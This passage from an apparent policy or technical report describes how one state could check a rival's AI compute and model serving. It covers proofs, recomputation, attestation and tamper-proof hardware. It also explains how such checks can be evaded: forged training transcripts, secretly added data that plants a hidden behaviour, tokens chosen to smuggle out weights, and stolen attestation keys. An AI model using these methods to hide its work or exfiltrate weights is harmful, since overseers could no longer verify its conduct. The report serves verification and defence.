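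Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by having the trainer prove how well the finished model predicts test texts instead. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to fit them. The proof doesn't reveal the weights. For texts of 512 tokens, they estimate a proving time of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. They got these totals by timing the main operations separately on artificial data and adding them up.

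A proof of this type can support a claim about a model's quality, but it would not help State B much in checking compliance with a rule against training, because it does not show which data State A used, how much computing the training took, or when it happened.

### What the proof leaves open

A proof applies to the integer version of a model, which gives different answers from the ordinary version. Solberg compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on a standard collection of texts and found that their preferred next token differed at 13.7 per cent of positions. For FlashProve, he cites disagreement at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions on two sets of texts. The integer version need not be much worse. For two newer Qwen models, Solberg found scores within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But after one different token, the rest of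 an answer usually changes too. State A therefore has to serve its customers with the integer version from the start, rather than serve the ordinary version and prove the answers afterwards with the integer one.

Most of these systems also reveal the model's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and how they connect. Sanjaya and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both assume that the verifier knows it. A company or a government may want to keep its architecture secret. One part of Wang's system uses a proof program of fixed size, in which smaller models leave some rows empty, so the proving time is the same for every width he tested. A larger program of this type might be a partial remedy because it could hide a model's exact dimensions, but every model would then take as long to prove as the largest.

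Customers' questions need protection too. In Solberg's system, the verifier must see the full question and answer. Wang's system lets State A hide the question behind a cryptographic commitment, so an auditor can check the proof without reading the question.

Mistakes in the proof program are more dangerous, because they can let false statements pass. Numbers in a proof wrap around at the prime *p*, so a sum that is too large can look like a small one. If *p* were 101, a result of 105 would pass as 4. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and he had to show for every step that no value, honest or dishonest, could exceed it. Lookup arguments have a similar weakness. If State A uses the made-up row 5 exactly *p* times, the fractions add up to *p*/(*Z* − 5), which wraps around to zero, and the false row disappears from the equation. A run of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, enough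 for this to happen, so Solberg divides them into batches smaller than *p*.

The Fiat–Shamir transform adds a further risk. The sum-check protocol is safe because State A can't predict State B's random values, but with Fiat–Shamir, State A computes those values itself. In 2025 cryptographers showed that, in some proof systems, someone who designs the program being proved can exploit this to make a false result pass. The two states should therefore agree on the program in advance, and neither should let the other write it alone. State B could also avoid the problem by sending the random values itself, round by round, but the exchange would then convince only State B, since outsiders couldn't rule out that the two states had agreed on the values beforehand.

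Developers have begun to check their mathematics by computer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which extends proofs to commercial AI services, comes with 696 definitions and theorems in Lean, a programming language that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. Dalal used Anthropic's model Claude to write such proofs for his company's tool, though he doesn't consider this a substitute for peer review. The Lean proofs for the original FlashProve cover the protocol but not the software that carries it out, which its developers have only tested. A programming error in the software that checks zero-knowledge proofs could still make State B accept a false one.

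Some proofs may also become insecure over time. Wang notes that the commitments in *NanoZK* would not be secure against a quantum computer, which matters if a treaty is meant to last for decades.

### How many answers State A could prove

Suppose a proof costs *k* times as much computing as the answer, and State A sets aside a share *s* of the data centre for proofs. The share of answers it can prove is then

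*s* / (*k*(1 − *s*)).

Solberg's measurements put *k* at up to 50:

| Share of computing used for proofs | Share of answers proved |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 450 |
| 50% | 1 in 50 |
| 98% | all |

State A would need about 51 times as many chips to prove every answer as it needs to serve its customers, which no operator would accept. But a large site could prove enough answers with a small share of its computing. In Cankaya's example of 17 billion requests a day, one per cent of the computing would be enough for about 3.4 million proofs. State B needs only about 3,000 random checks to expose a 0.1 per cent rate of false records, and proofs for those checks would use less than a thousandth of one per cent of the site's computing. If each proof were the size of Solberg's 4,096-token proof, State B would receive about 420 gigabytes a day and could check it all in 16 hours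 on a single processor core.

The estimate depends on *k*, which Solberg measured for models with about 32 billion weights and without hiding them. Hiding the weights may not change *k* much, since he reports that FlashProve, which does hide them, takes about as long as his system for each token and each weight in use. Even if *k* were 1,560, as in the test of zkGPT, one per cent of the computing would be enough for about 110,000 proofs a day. The computing needed for proofs is therefore no longer the main obstacle to checking a sample of State A's answers, provided State A is willing to serve integer models whose architecture State B knows.

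## Checking a computation by running it again

The zero-knowledge systems require State A to serve an integer version of its model, and a proof can take 50 times as much computing as producing the answer. Recomputation avoids both problems. State A declares the model, the input, the settings and the output. A checker then runs the same model on the same input and compares the results.

The settings include the *seed*, a number the software uses to make its random choices of tokens. An honest rerun with the same seed should produce the same choices.

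As in DeepProve, the checker runs the question and State A's finished answer through the model in one pass and works out which token the model would have picked at each position. This avoids generating the answer again, when a single different token could change the rest of it. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, this runs at 3 to 10 times the speed of generating text, because the chip can process all the positions at once.

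### Where the checker can sit

The checker needs the model weights, which State A will not give to State B, so the rerun has to happen on a machine that State A allows to hold the weights and State B trusts to report the result. Rinberg and colleagues propose a separate verification server that reruns a random selection of logged answers. Ordinary access controls may be enough to isolate it, or the operator can disconnect it from almost everything else. The server doesn't have to keep up with customer requests, so its designers can put security ahead of speed.

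Their design is for a company that fears an intruder in its own data centre. They assume that the server runs trustworthy code, that nobody can alter the log, and that nobody can predict which answers the server will check. State B can't assume any of this about a server that State A controls. Both states would have to inspect the machine and its software before State A loaded the weights. The machine could then check the weights against the approved list and, like the isolated facility described earlier, output only a verdict.

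### Why honest reruns differ

Because AI chips round the result at every step, the order of a series of additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

```
(1,000 + 4) + 4:   1,004 rounds to 1,000, then 1,004 rounds to 1,000
1,000 + (4 + 4):   4 + 4 = 8, then 1,008 rounds to 1,010
```

Real chips keep more digits, but one entry of a matrix product can be the sum of thousands of numbers, and a chip splits that sum among many units working in parallel. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, measured what determines the order:

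- **The chip.** Two versions of Nvidia's A100 gave identical results, and so did the H100 and H200, but the A100 and H100 differed because their circuits add numbers in different groups.
- **The parallel layout.** Placing successive layers on different chips changed nothing. Splitting a single layer between chips can change the result, because the chips then have to add up partial sums.
- **The software.** A major update of Nvidia's CUDA software changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent.
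- **The batch size.** A chip answers several users at once, and the number of users affects how the software divides the sums. What the other users wrote made no difference.

Such differences are usually too small to affect the answer, but they can change which token is chosen when two have almost equal scores. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model was given the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the highest-scoring token was always chosen.

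Cankaya argues that these differences only look random. When he kept all the conditions fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit. The one exception was a type of routine, used for some compressed models, that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching. Repeated runs were identical, but the batch size and the type of processor could change the results. With one compressed format, the content of the other inputs in the batch also affected the results.

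*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) repeated runs of a fixed model on the same input, and only 16 of 20 repeats matched the first run token for token.

### Recording enough for an exact replay

According to Cankaya, a checker can reproduce every bit of a run on Nvidia chips if the software avoids order-of-arrival routines and State A records:

1. the chip model
2. the exact weights, in the compressed format it used
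3. how it divided the work among chips, both for reading the question and for generating the answer
4. the version of every piece of software, including any custom routines
5. the number of requests in the batch at each step.

The checker also needs the input, the seed and the other settings for picking tokens. Only the batch size changes from step to step, so the extra record is one number per step. State A can also store a hash of the values in the model's last layer at the end of the text. Those values depend on nearly all the earlier calculations, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the whole run matches. The hashes must match exactly, so State A has no margin of error to exploit.

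The checker doesn't need the same chips as State A. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in one attention block for a text of 4,000 tokens. It failed for some very short texts on the H100. At 100 tokens, Nvidia's software switched to a proprietary routine, and 37.9 per cent of the values in one step differed. The program also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Cankaya says most leading models are of this type, and he expects the method to extend to them because they need no new kinds of arithmetic.

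Cankaya estimates how many server processors are needed to rerun the work of a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Rerunning 3,200 answers a day, at 6,000 tokens each, would take about three processors, and rerunning a sample of 32,000 much longer texts would take about 275. Imitating the rounding multiplies both figures by at least ten, giving a range from about 30 processors to at least 2,750. Even the upper figure is small for a site with 200,000 AI chips.

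The smaller sample would be large enough to expose a 0.1 per cent rate of false records if each answer were picked independently, but Cankaya's 3,200 answers come from 50 batches of 64. If State A put all its false records into 0.1 per cent of its batches, 50 random batches would include at least one false batch only about 5 per cent of the time. State B should therefore draw single answers from many different batches.

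An exact replay can expose some undeclared work that a rough comparison would miss. For example, State A might report a batch of ten requests but run twelve, two of them secret. When Cankaya reran work on a different chip without imitating the original chip's rounding, a change of compression format was easy to detect, but a false batch size could not be distinguished from noise. An exact replay can detect a false batch size, though not always, because some batch sizes give identical results.

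State A could also use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Cankaya cites one version that slows the chips by about 20 per cent, and a claim by the Chinese company DeepSeek that its version slows them very little. The checker would then no longer need to know the batch size, but it couldn't tell from the output if State A had misreported it. An agreement might therefore require software whose results depend on the batch size.

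*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) also fixes the order of operations across different chips. Its software library, RepOps, calculates the entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds up the terms within each entry one by one. A checker can then use a different chip without imitating State A's. On an A100, RepOps added 58 per cent to the running time of a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 98 per cent for one with 8 billion. RepOps works only on a single chip and with 32-bit numbers, while developers commonly spread large models over many chips and use shorter numbers to save memory.

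### Testing whether a difference is innocent

If State A can't record all these details, State B has to decide how large a difference to tolerate. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a method called Token-DiFR, which uses the seed. The software gives each possible token a score, adds a random number derived from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total. The checker can compute the same totals, apart from rounding. Suppose it gets 8.00 for "river" and 7.98 for "stream", and State A's answer has "stream". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.02. A gap of 3 would be much more suspicious, but honest runs on different chips occasionally produce one, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens.

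Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They used 2,000 prompts and collected about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. Some set-ups were honest but ran on other chips or software, and others contained a deliberate change. The table gives results for the hardest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs from a mixture of chips. A score of 1 means the test separates honest from altered runs perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. The scores count only tests with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent.

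| Tokens checked | Weights compressed to 4 bits | Stored attention data compressed to 8 bits | Slightly more random choice of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's main result is a score above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit compression with 300 tokens. That score covers all false-alarm rates, including ones too high for rival governments to accept. To keep false alarms below 1 per cent, State B would need closer to 1,000 tokens, or about two 500-token answers. Even with 10,000 tokens, the test failed to detect the change in the last column, a rise in the "temperature" setting from 1.0 to 1.1. When the checker used the same chips and software as the provider, the test detected it within a few thousand tokens.

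Token-DiFR requires no extra computing from the provider, but the provider has to disclose the seed and its procedure for picking tokens. A simpler test that doesn't need the seed measures how improbable each token was. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average improbability of its tokens looked normal, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

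The second method, Activation-DiFR, compares short summaries of the model's internal values and detects 4-bit compression within two to four tokens. For the 8-bit change in the table, the most accurate version needed less than half a byte of extra data per token when the chips matched and 30 bytes when they didn't. However, Activation-DiFR can't show that the model wrote the text, because a provider could write any answer, run it through the correct model, and submit genuine summaries.

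Both methods require the parties to agree on how much honest results can vary. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, one widely used software package deviated about as much as the 8-bit compression did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main baseline. State A would benefit from including such a package in the baseline, just as it benefits from a high normal error rate. A large deviation doesn't prove cheating. When the researchers tested five public services running the same Llama model, two of those that deviated most were using an older conversation format, which probably explained much of the difference.

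### Messages hidden in answers

Anyone who can choose between nearly equal tokens can also use those choices to send secret messages. An intruder who controls the server could pick "river" to send a 1 and "stream" to send a 0, and gradually smuggle out the model's weights in ordinary-looking answers. In the running example, State A could send the results of undeclared work out of the site the same way, even if State B recorded all the traffic.

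Rinberg and colleagues calculate how much information an attacker could send this way without failing the check. A position carries no secret information if the checker would accept only one token there, and at most one bit if it would accept two. They tested four models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the possible leak to less than 0.5 per cent, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days.

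The paper gives two false-alarm rates for this result, below 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the introduction. For a million honest tokens, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false flags and the second would mean 100. The prompts also came from ordinary conversations, and Rinberg and colleagues say that a motivated attacker might find prompts with more near-ties, which would allow a faster leak.

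*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds up mismatches over many answers, so evidence of a slow leak can accumulate. It controls false alarms only if the error rates measured on trusted runs hold for live traffic. Cankaya points out that statistical tests can limit the hidden channel but can't close it, which is a reason to prefer exact replay where possible.

### Settling a dispute with a weak referee

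If the checker and State A get different results, each side can blame the other's machine. *Refereed delegation*, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described in 2013, settles such disputes without a third full run. Two provers run the same computation and commit to its state, meaning all the values in memory, as they go. Suppose the computation has a million steps, and the provers agree on the starting state but not on the result.

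1. The referee gets a hash of the state after step 500,000 from each prover.
2. If the hashes match, the referee searches the second half. If they differ, it searches the first half.
3. It repeats this with the middle of the remaining range. Fewer than 1,000 steps remain after 10 rounds, and one step remains after 20.
4. The provers agree on the state before this step but not on the state after it. The referee computes the step itself and sees which prover was wrong.

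The referee's work hardly grows with the length of the computation, because doubling the number of steps adds only one round. Verde, by Arun and colleagues, adapts the method to AI models. Hashes are small, so the provers can send up to about 100 at a time, which would narrow a million steps to one in three rounds. The provers save the model's state only at intervals and rerun the disputed interval when necessary. With 100 saved states per round, this adds about 1 per cent to the computing, but for a model with 8 billion weights the saved states take several terabytes.

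A single training step may still be too much for a weak referee to recompute. Verde therefore searches within the step for the first operation, such as a matrix product, on which the provers disagree. Recomputing that operation takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

The result is reliable only if at least one prover is honest. If both submit the same false result, there is no dispute to settle, and if they submit different false results, the referee rejects one and accepts the other. Verde also needs RepOps to make honest provers' results match bit for bit, because otherwise the referee could blame one of them for a rounding difference.

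State B can't be the second prover because it doesn't have the weights, but the jointly inspected checking machine could be. If the machine's result differed from State A's, a small device that both governments had examined could recompute the disputed operation. The governments would then have to trust that device, but it does one simple calculation and is easier to examine than a rack of AI chips.

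### Replaying a training run

To make a training run checkable, State A keeps a *training transcript*. The transcript contains the starting weights, the data in the order used, the code and settings, and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A checker can then rerun single segments of the training, as in *SciCheck*. Rerunning a segment takes as much computing as running it the first time.

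Jia and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as *proof-of-learning*. As Arun and colleagues describe it, the checker repeats the segments in which the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest training changes them gradually. Shavit's 2023 proposal connects transcripts to the chip inspections described earlier. If inspectors found a snapshot of a model's weights on a chip, the owner would have to produce a transcript of a permitted training run that leads to those weights.

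Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for evidence that a transcript lists the right data. Models tend to memorise some of the data they have just been trained on, so the checker tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of having memorised the data listed just before it in the transcript. This takes less computation than repeating the training, but it gives statistical evidence rather than proof.

Forged transcripts remained a concern because a forger doesn't have to carry out the declared run, only produce a transcript that passes the checks. The forger can exploit any margin the checker allows for rounding differences, as well as a predictable choice of segments to check. Arun and colleagues report that other researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks, and consider these checking methods suitable perhaps only for low-value tasks.

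Later work addresses both weaknesses. *SciCheck* draws the segments at random after the commitments, and exact replay removes the margin for rounding. Besides RepOps, Arun and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in which the trainer calculates with extra digits and records how it rounded in doubtful cases. With this method, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and a model with 1.5 billion weights needed 18 megabytes of records per step, or 1.8 terabytes for 100,000 steps. Arun and colleagues object that nobody can guarantee the method's assumption that rounding errors never spread beyond the extra digits.

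Exact replay is harder for training than for inference. Some training software adds partial results in the order they arrive, which Cankaya identified as the source of true randomness. Fixed-order alternatives exist, and he says leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce. But his experiments cover only inference, and Arun and colleagues leave training on several chips to future work, so neither paper demonstrates an exact replay of a large training run.

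Random replay, like sampling answers, can miss a single decisive forgery, such as one segment in which State A secretly added data to plant a hidden behaviour. Refereed delegation would find the forgery if the second prover were honest, but that prover would have to repeat the entire training run.

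## Chips that attest to what they run

Proving or recomputing an answer takes extra computation, so State A can do it only for a sample of answers. Attestation can cover every answer with little extra computation, because the chip that does the work also signs a statement about the software it is running. But State B has to trust a chip that sits in State A's building.

Attestation relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner. Chipmakers sell this protection mainly for cloud computing, where customers run programs on somebody else's machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that this protection separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. In the running example, State B wants to be sure that State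 A can't change the software without the signed statement changing too. It isn't interested in keeping the data secret from the operator, because State A both runs the chips and controls the data.

### How a chip attests

Suppose State B wants to know what one processor at the data centre is running.

1. Before selling the processor, the maker places a secret key in it and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
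2. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. Engineers call this hash the *measurement*.
3. State B sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the random number.
5. State B checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the maker's main public key, and compares the measurement with the hash it expected.

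```
maker's main key
  └─ signs the certificate of a product line
       └─ signs the certificate of this processor
            └─ signs the report:
                 measurement     9f3a...c2
                 random number   58213904
                 extra data      4e07...b1
```

Without the random number, State A could save a valid report on Monday, load different software on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. The report also lists the version of the chip's *firmware*, the built-in software that runs the hardware, so State B can reject chips with known flaws.

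The weights usually load after the machine has started, so the measurement doesn't cover them. The approved software can hash the weights and put the result in the extra data. State B can rely on that hash because the measurement identifies the program that computed it. The software can also create a new signing key inside the protected area, include the public half in the report, and sign every answer with the secret half. Each record in State A's log would then carry a signature that State B could trace to a genuine chip.

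The comparison in step 5 is difficult because State B has to know which measurement to expect. Ideally, both states would compile the agreed source code themselves and get identical files. Commercial cloud services do not yet offer this, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that uses such processors. Google publishes the start-up firmware of its protected machines as a compiled program, without the source code. Microsoft publishes source code for the corresponding layer of its service, but outsiders can't confirm that the running program comes from that code.

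### Adding a GPU

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole *virtual machine*, a computer simulated in software on a physical one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds. AI models run mainly on GPUs, so this protection has to extend to the GPUs attached to the processor.

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode connects a GPU to this virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the GPU starts in a protected state and encrypts its link to the processor. The verifier receives one report from the processor about the virtual machine and another from the GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only after the chain of attestations has passed. If the model runs on several GPUs, they also encrypt the traffic between them. Data in the GPU's memory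 stays unencrypted, but access controls keep other software out.

On large servers, the reports don't cover how the switches between GPUs are configured. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested NVIDIA's B300, where switches connect eight GPUs and the operator divides the GPUs into groups for different customers. A customer can verify the virtual machine, the GPUs and the state of their connections, but not the program that set up the switches or the tables that determine where traffic goes. State B would have to trust State A about both.

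### What State B learns and whom it trusts

A valid report shows that a chip with a certified key loaded software with the expected hash, and that the chip signed the report after State B sent its random number. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, stresses that the report shows which code the chip loaded but not whether that code is correct. If State A exploits a flaw in the approved software to take control of it after it starts, the measurement stays the same.

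The report also doesn't show where the chip is. The Ritual engineer notes that he could run Google's published firmware in a basement, and the report would look exactly like one from a Google data centre. Attestation also covers only the chips that State B queries.

State B has to trust everyone who could make a false report look valid:

| Who | What State B relies on them to do |
|---|---|
| Designer of the chip | include no hidden function that signs false measurements |
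| Factory | build the design without changes |
| Holder of the maker's keys | certify only genuine chips and keep the keys secret |
| Author of the firmware | measure everything that matters and leave no exploitable errors |
| Anyone with physical access | leave the running machine alone |

One company can fill several of these roles. AMD designs its processors, writes their firmware and certifies their keys. Adding an NVIDIA GPU brings in a second company that fills the same roles.

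A government may also have power over these companies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the key material for the processors they sell, and that a court or security agency could secretly force them to hand it over. The author calls this speculative. But if State A were the United States, State B would have to consider it, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies.

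The last row of the table is the most serious problem for the two states. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that a cloud customer doesn't trust the cloud company's software, but does trust the company not to attack the hardware physically. This can be reasonable when the company has guards, a reputation and little to gain from spying on one customer. In the running example, however, State A hosts the hardware, and State B is trying to check State A's claims.

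### Speed and model size

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with and without protection on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. For a model with 229 billion weights, protection reduced the number of tokens per second by about 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and 3 per cent on eight. The reduction was about 14 per cent for very short answers, and 34 to 39 per cent for a small model on one GPU with unsuitable software settings. Training on all eight GPUs took 11 to 13 per cent longer with protection, or 24 per cent longer for a version that used 8-bit numbers.

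Yin and Wang measured losses of 13 to 27 per cent on a B300 for several models, although the GPU itself calculated at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The delay came from moving data between the processor and the GPU, where each transfer adds a fixed delay and transfers have to wait for each other. For one model, changing one setting recovered 57 per cent of the loss. Both studies trace most of the avoidable loss to software written for unprotected GPUs, so their findings differ less than their headline figures. Employees of companies that sell confidential computing wrote both studies, and Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once. But even a loss of 27 per cent is small compared with the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof.

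Model size is a tighter limit than speed. Eight B200s, each with about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, hold about 1.5 terabytes, which is enough for a one-terabyte model and the data it needs while answering. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that current systems are generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

Larger models have to run on several servers, and the protected mode blocks GPUs from exchanging data directly between servers. The data has to travel through the processors and over the slow encrypted link instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect, so State B can't use their training figures to estimate how much protection would slow a run on thousands of GPUs. They expect a new standard for connecting devices securely to remove the need for this indirect route, but the hardware and drivers they tested do not yet support it.

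A newer NVIDIA system puts 72 GPUs and 36 processors in one rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for the whole rack at nearly full speed, though the speed is still only NVIDIA's own claim. VentureBeat describes the system as the first platform to protect processors, GPUs and their connections at this scale. If it works as advertised, one protected unit would have nine times as many GPUs as the servers in the two studies, enough for much larger models.

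### The physical attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, researchers at KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham published an attack called Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published two more, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require access to the machine and affect SGX, an older Intel technology that protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
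|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | access to protected memory |
| WireTap | under $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory | a key for signing attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | keys for signing attestation reports |

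The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, and the one for TEE.fail comes from SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected by TEE.fail. A year earlier, according to SecurityWeek, a similar attack called BadRAM had broken AMD's protection with equipment that cost $10.

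For State B, the stolen keys matter more than the exposed data. Someone who has a genuine chip's signing key can sign any measurement, and State B's checks will all pass. According to the Ritual engineer, the TEE.fail researchers made a report with meaningless measurements, and Intel's checking software gave it the highest trust level. The attack also undermines GPU attestation, even though the researchers took the keys from the processor, because NVIDIA's system depends on the processor's protected virtual machine. An attacker could therefore run AI workloads without protection while appearing to have it.

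Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products resist physical attacks. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD planned no countermeasures, and nobody had found evidence of criminals or spies using TEE.fail. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) agrees that the makers had always excluded physical attacks. Schneier objects that these systems are meant to protect data from whoever holds the machine. The makers' position is defensible for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company, but it does not help State B, which needs protection from the owner of the building.

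A software update can't repair the weakness. *TEE Anchor*, a paper from September 2026, traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the memory encryption built into the processors, and describes waiting for a robust hardware fix in 2026 as unrealistic. The TEE.fail researchers recommend changes to the software that runs inside the protected area, but these are likely to be expensive. *TEE Anchor* also notes that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack, but in the running example the guards work for State A.

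Intel has proposed a partial remedy, which the Ritual engineer considers the most important near-term development. An operator would sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, and the verifier would accept attestations only from processors with such a statement. After a suspected theft, the operator could reset the processor, giving it a new identity and making reports under the old one useless. Intel had not yet released the tools when he wrote. The proposal would help State B only if someone other than State A signed the statements, such as joint inspectors who had sealed the servers themselves.

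State B can also make an attack take more work by demanding a separate report from every declared processor. A stolen key then covers only one server. If each server holds eight GPUs, State A would need keys from 250 servers to hide a training run on 2,000 GPUs. The equipment would still be cheap, but more people would have to take part, and any of them might reveal the attack. This could deter a covert adversary, but it would not stop a government that could keep a small, loyal team working inside its own data centre for months.

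### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Commercial chips were not designed for this situation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware designed for it, called flexHEG. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work. The hardware would act as a neutral third party, checking a workload on the spot and reporting only the result to the other state. It has two main components.

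The *guarantee processor* is a small general-purpose processor, ideally with a public design, placed between the AI chip and everything else. It can read all data and instructions that enter or leave the chip, and can encrypt and sign data. Guarantee processors on different chips can exchange signed messages and combine their results. For example, each could count the calculations on its own chip, and together they could certify that a training run stayed below an agreed total without revealing the exact number.

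The *secure enclosure* surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, a separate circuit erases the secret keys so that nobody can use them to sign false reports. The two states could also have this circuit destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep the circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

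The enclosure's required strength depends on what the states want from it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the companion report on engineering, explains that for checking past work, it is enough for tampering to leave visible damage, because a covert adversary will not risk leaving traces on many devices. A promise about future work needs stronger protection, because a state that no longer cares about exposure could cut out the guarantee processor and keep using the chip unless removing the processor destroyed it.

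With the stronger enclosure, the hardware can enforce rules as well as report on them. The two states could program the guarantee processors at State A's site to load only weights whose hashes are on the approved list. Other rules could limit the size of training runs, require a current licence for certain work or keep chips from operating outside an approved area. The processors can enforce a rule only if they can detect a violation from the computation itself. If a model searches software for security holes, for example, they can't detect whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

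### Who can change the rules

AI methods change quickly, so the rules must be changeable, but State A must not be able to change them alone. Petrie and colleagues propose that the guarantee processor accept a new rule or firmware only if enough of the states named in advance have signed it. Different changes could require different signatures, and an update could alter the procedure for later updates. To ensure that security fixes reach every device, the processor could block its AI chip unless it received an update at regular intervals, such as every three months.

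This deadline gives the signatories a lot of power. If every update needs State B's signature, State B can shut down State A's data centre within three months by refusing to sign. If updates don't need State B's signature, the other signatories can weaken the rules without its consent. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several major states, so that none can use the rules for its own purposes, and irrevocably permitting a category of workloads. They also describe a version that only verifies and never blocks a chip, which would give State B less influence over State A's economy but leave State A free to break the agreement openly.

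Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that even under the stricter version, a state that makes its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing them without the enclosure.

### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding these functions. Building them into new AI chips gives the best security, but the authors estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop mattering for the most advanced models, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The authors wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for this decade. If chipmakers started in October 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between mid-2030 and late 2034.

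Adding separate parts to existing servers would be faster. One option is to replace the network card, which already handles data passing between servers, with a version that contains a guarantee processor. Another firm could do this without the chipmaker's help, and State B would not have to trust the AI chip's internal workings. The added part is easier to disconnect, though, so the server would still need an enclosure. A device that reads the GPU's memory directly would also conflict with NVIDIA's confidential computing, which blocks such access.

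New firmware on existing chips would be faster still, but the chip makers would have to sign it, and it would run on closed designs that are hard for outsiders to examine. The fastest option is to run checking software in the trusted execution environments that servers already have. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on ways to use such hardware to record how a model was trained. These environments have the weakness that the 2025 attacks exposed, so this option is useful mainly for gaining experience before better hardware is available.

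Cost would also affect adoption. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would accept an increase of 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation and 20 per cent if governments or company leaders strongly supported the system.

### Can anyone trust a rival's silicon?

An enclosure protects the chip against whoever holds it, but not against changes made at the factory. A modern chip has billions of transistors, and a few extra ones could make it sign false measurements or leak its keys. State B can't detect the alteration through attestation, because the altered chip produces the report.

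If State A's industry makes the guarantee processors, State B will worry that they help State A cheat, but if State B's industry makes them, State A will worry that they spy on its models or contain an off switch. China has questioned NVIDIA about its H20 chip over similar concerns. Supporters of flexHEG have several replies, but each removes only part of the problem.

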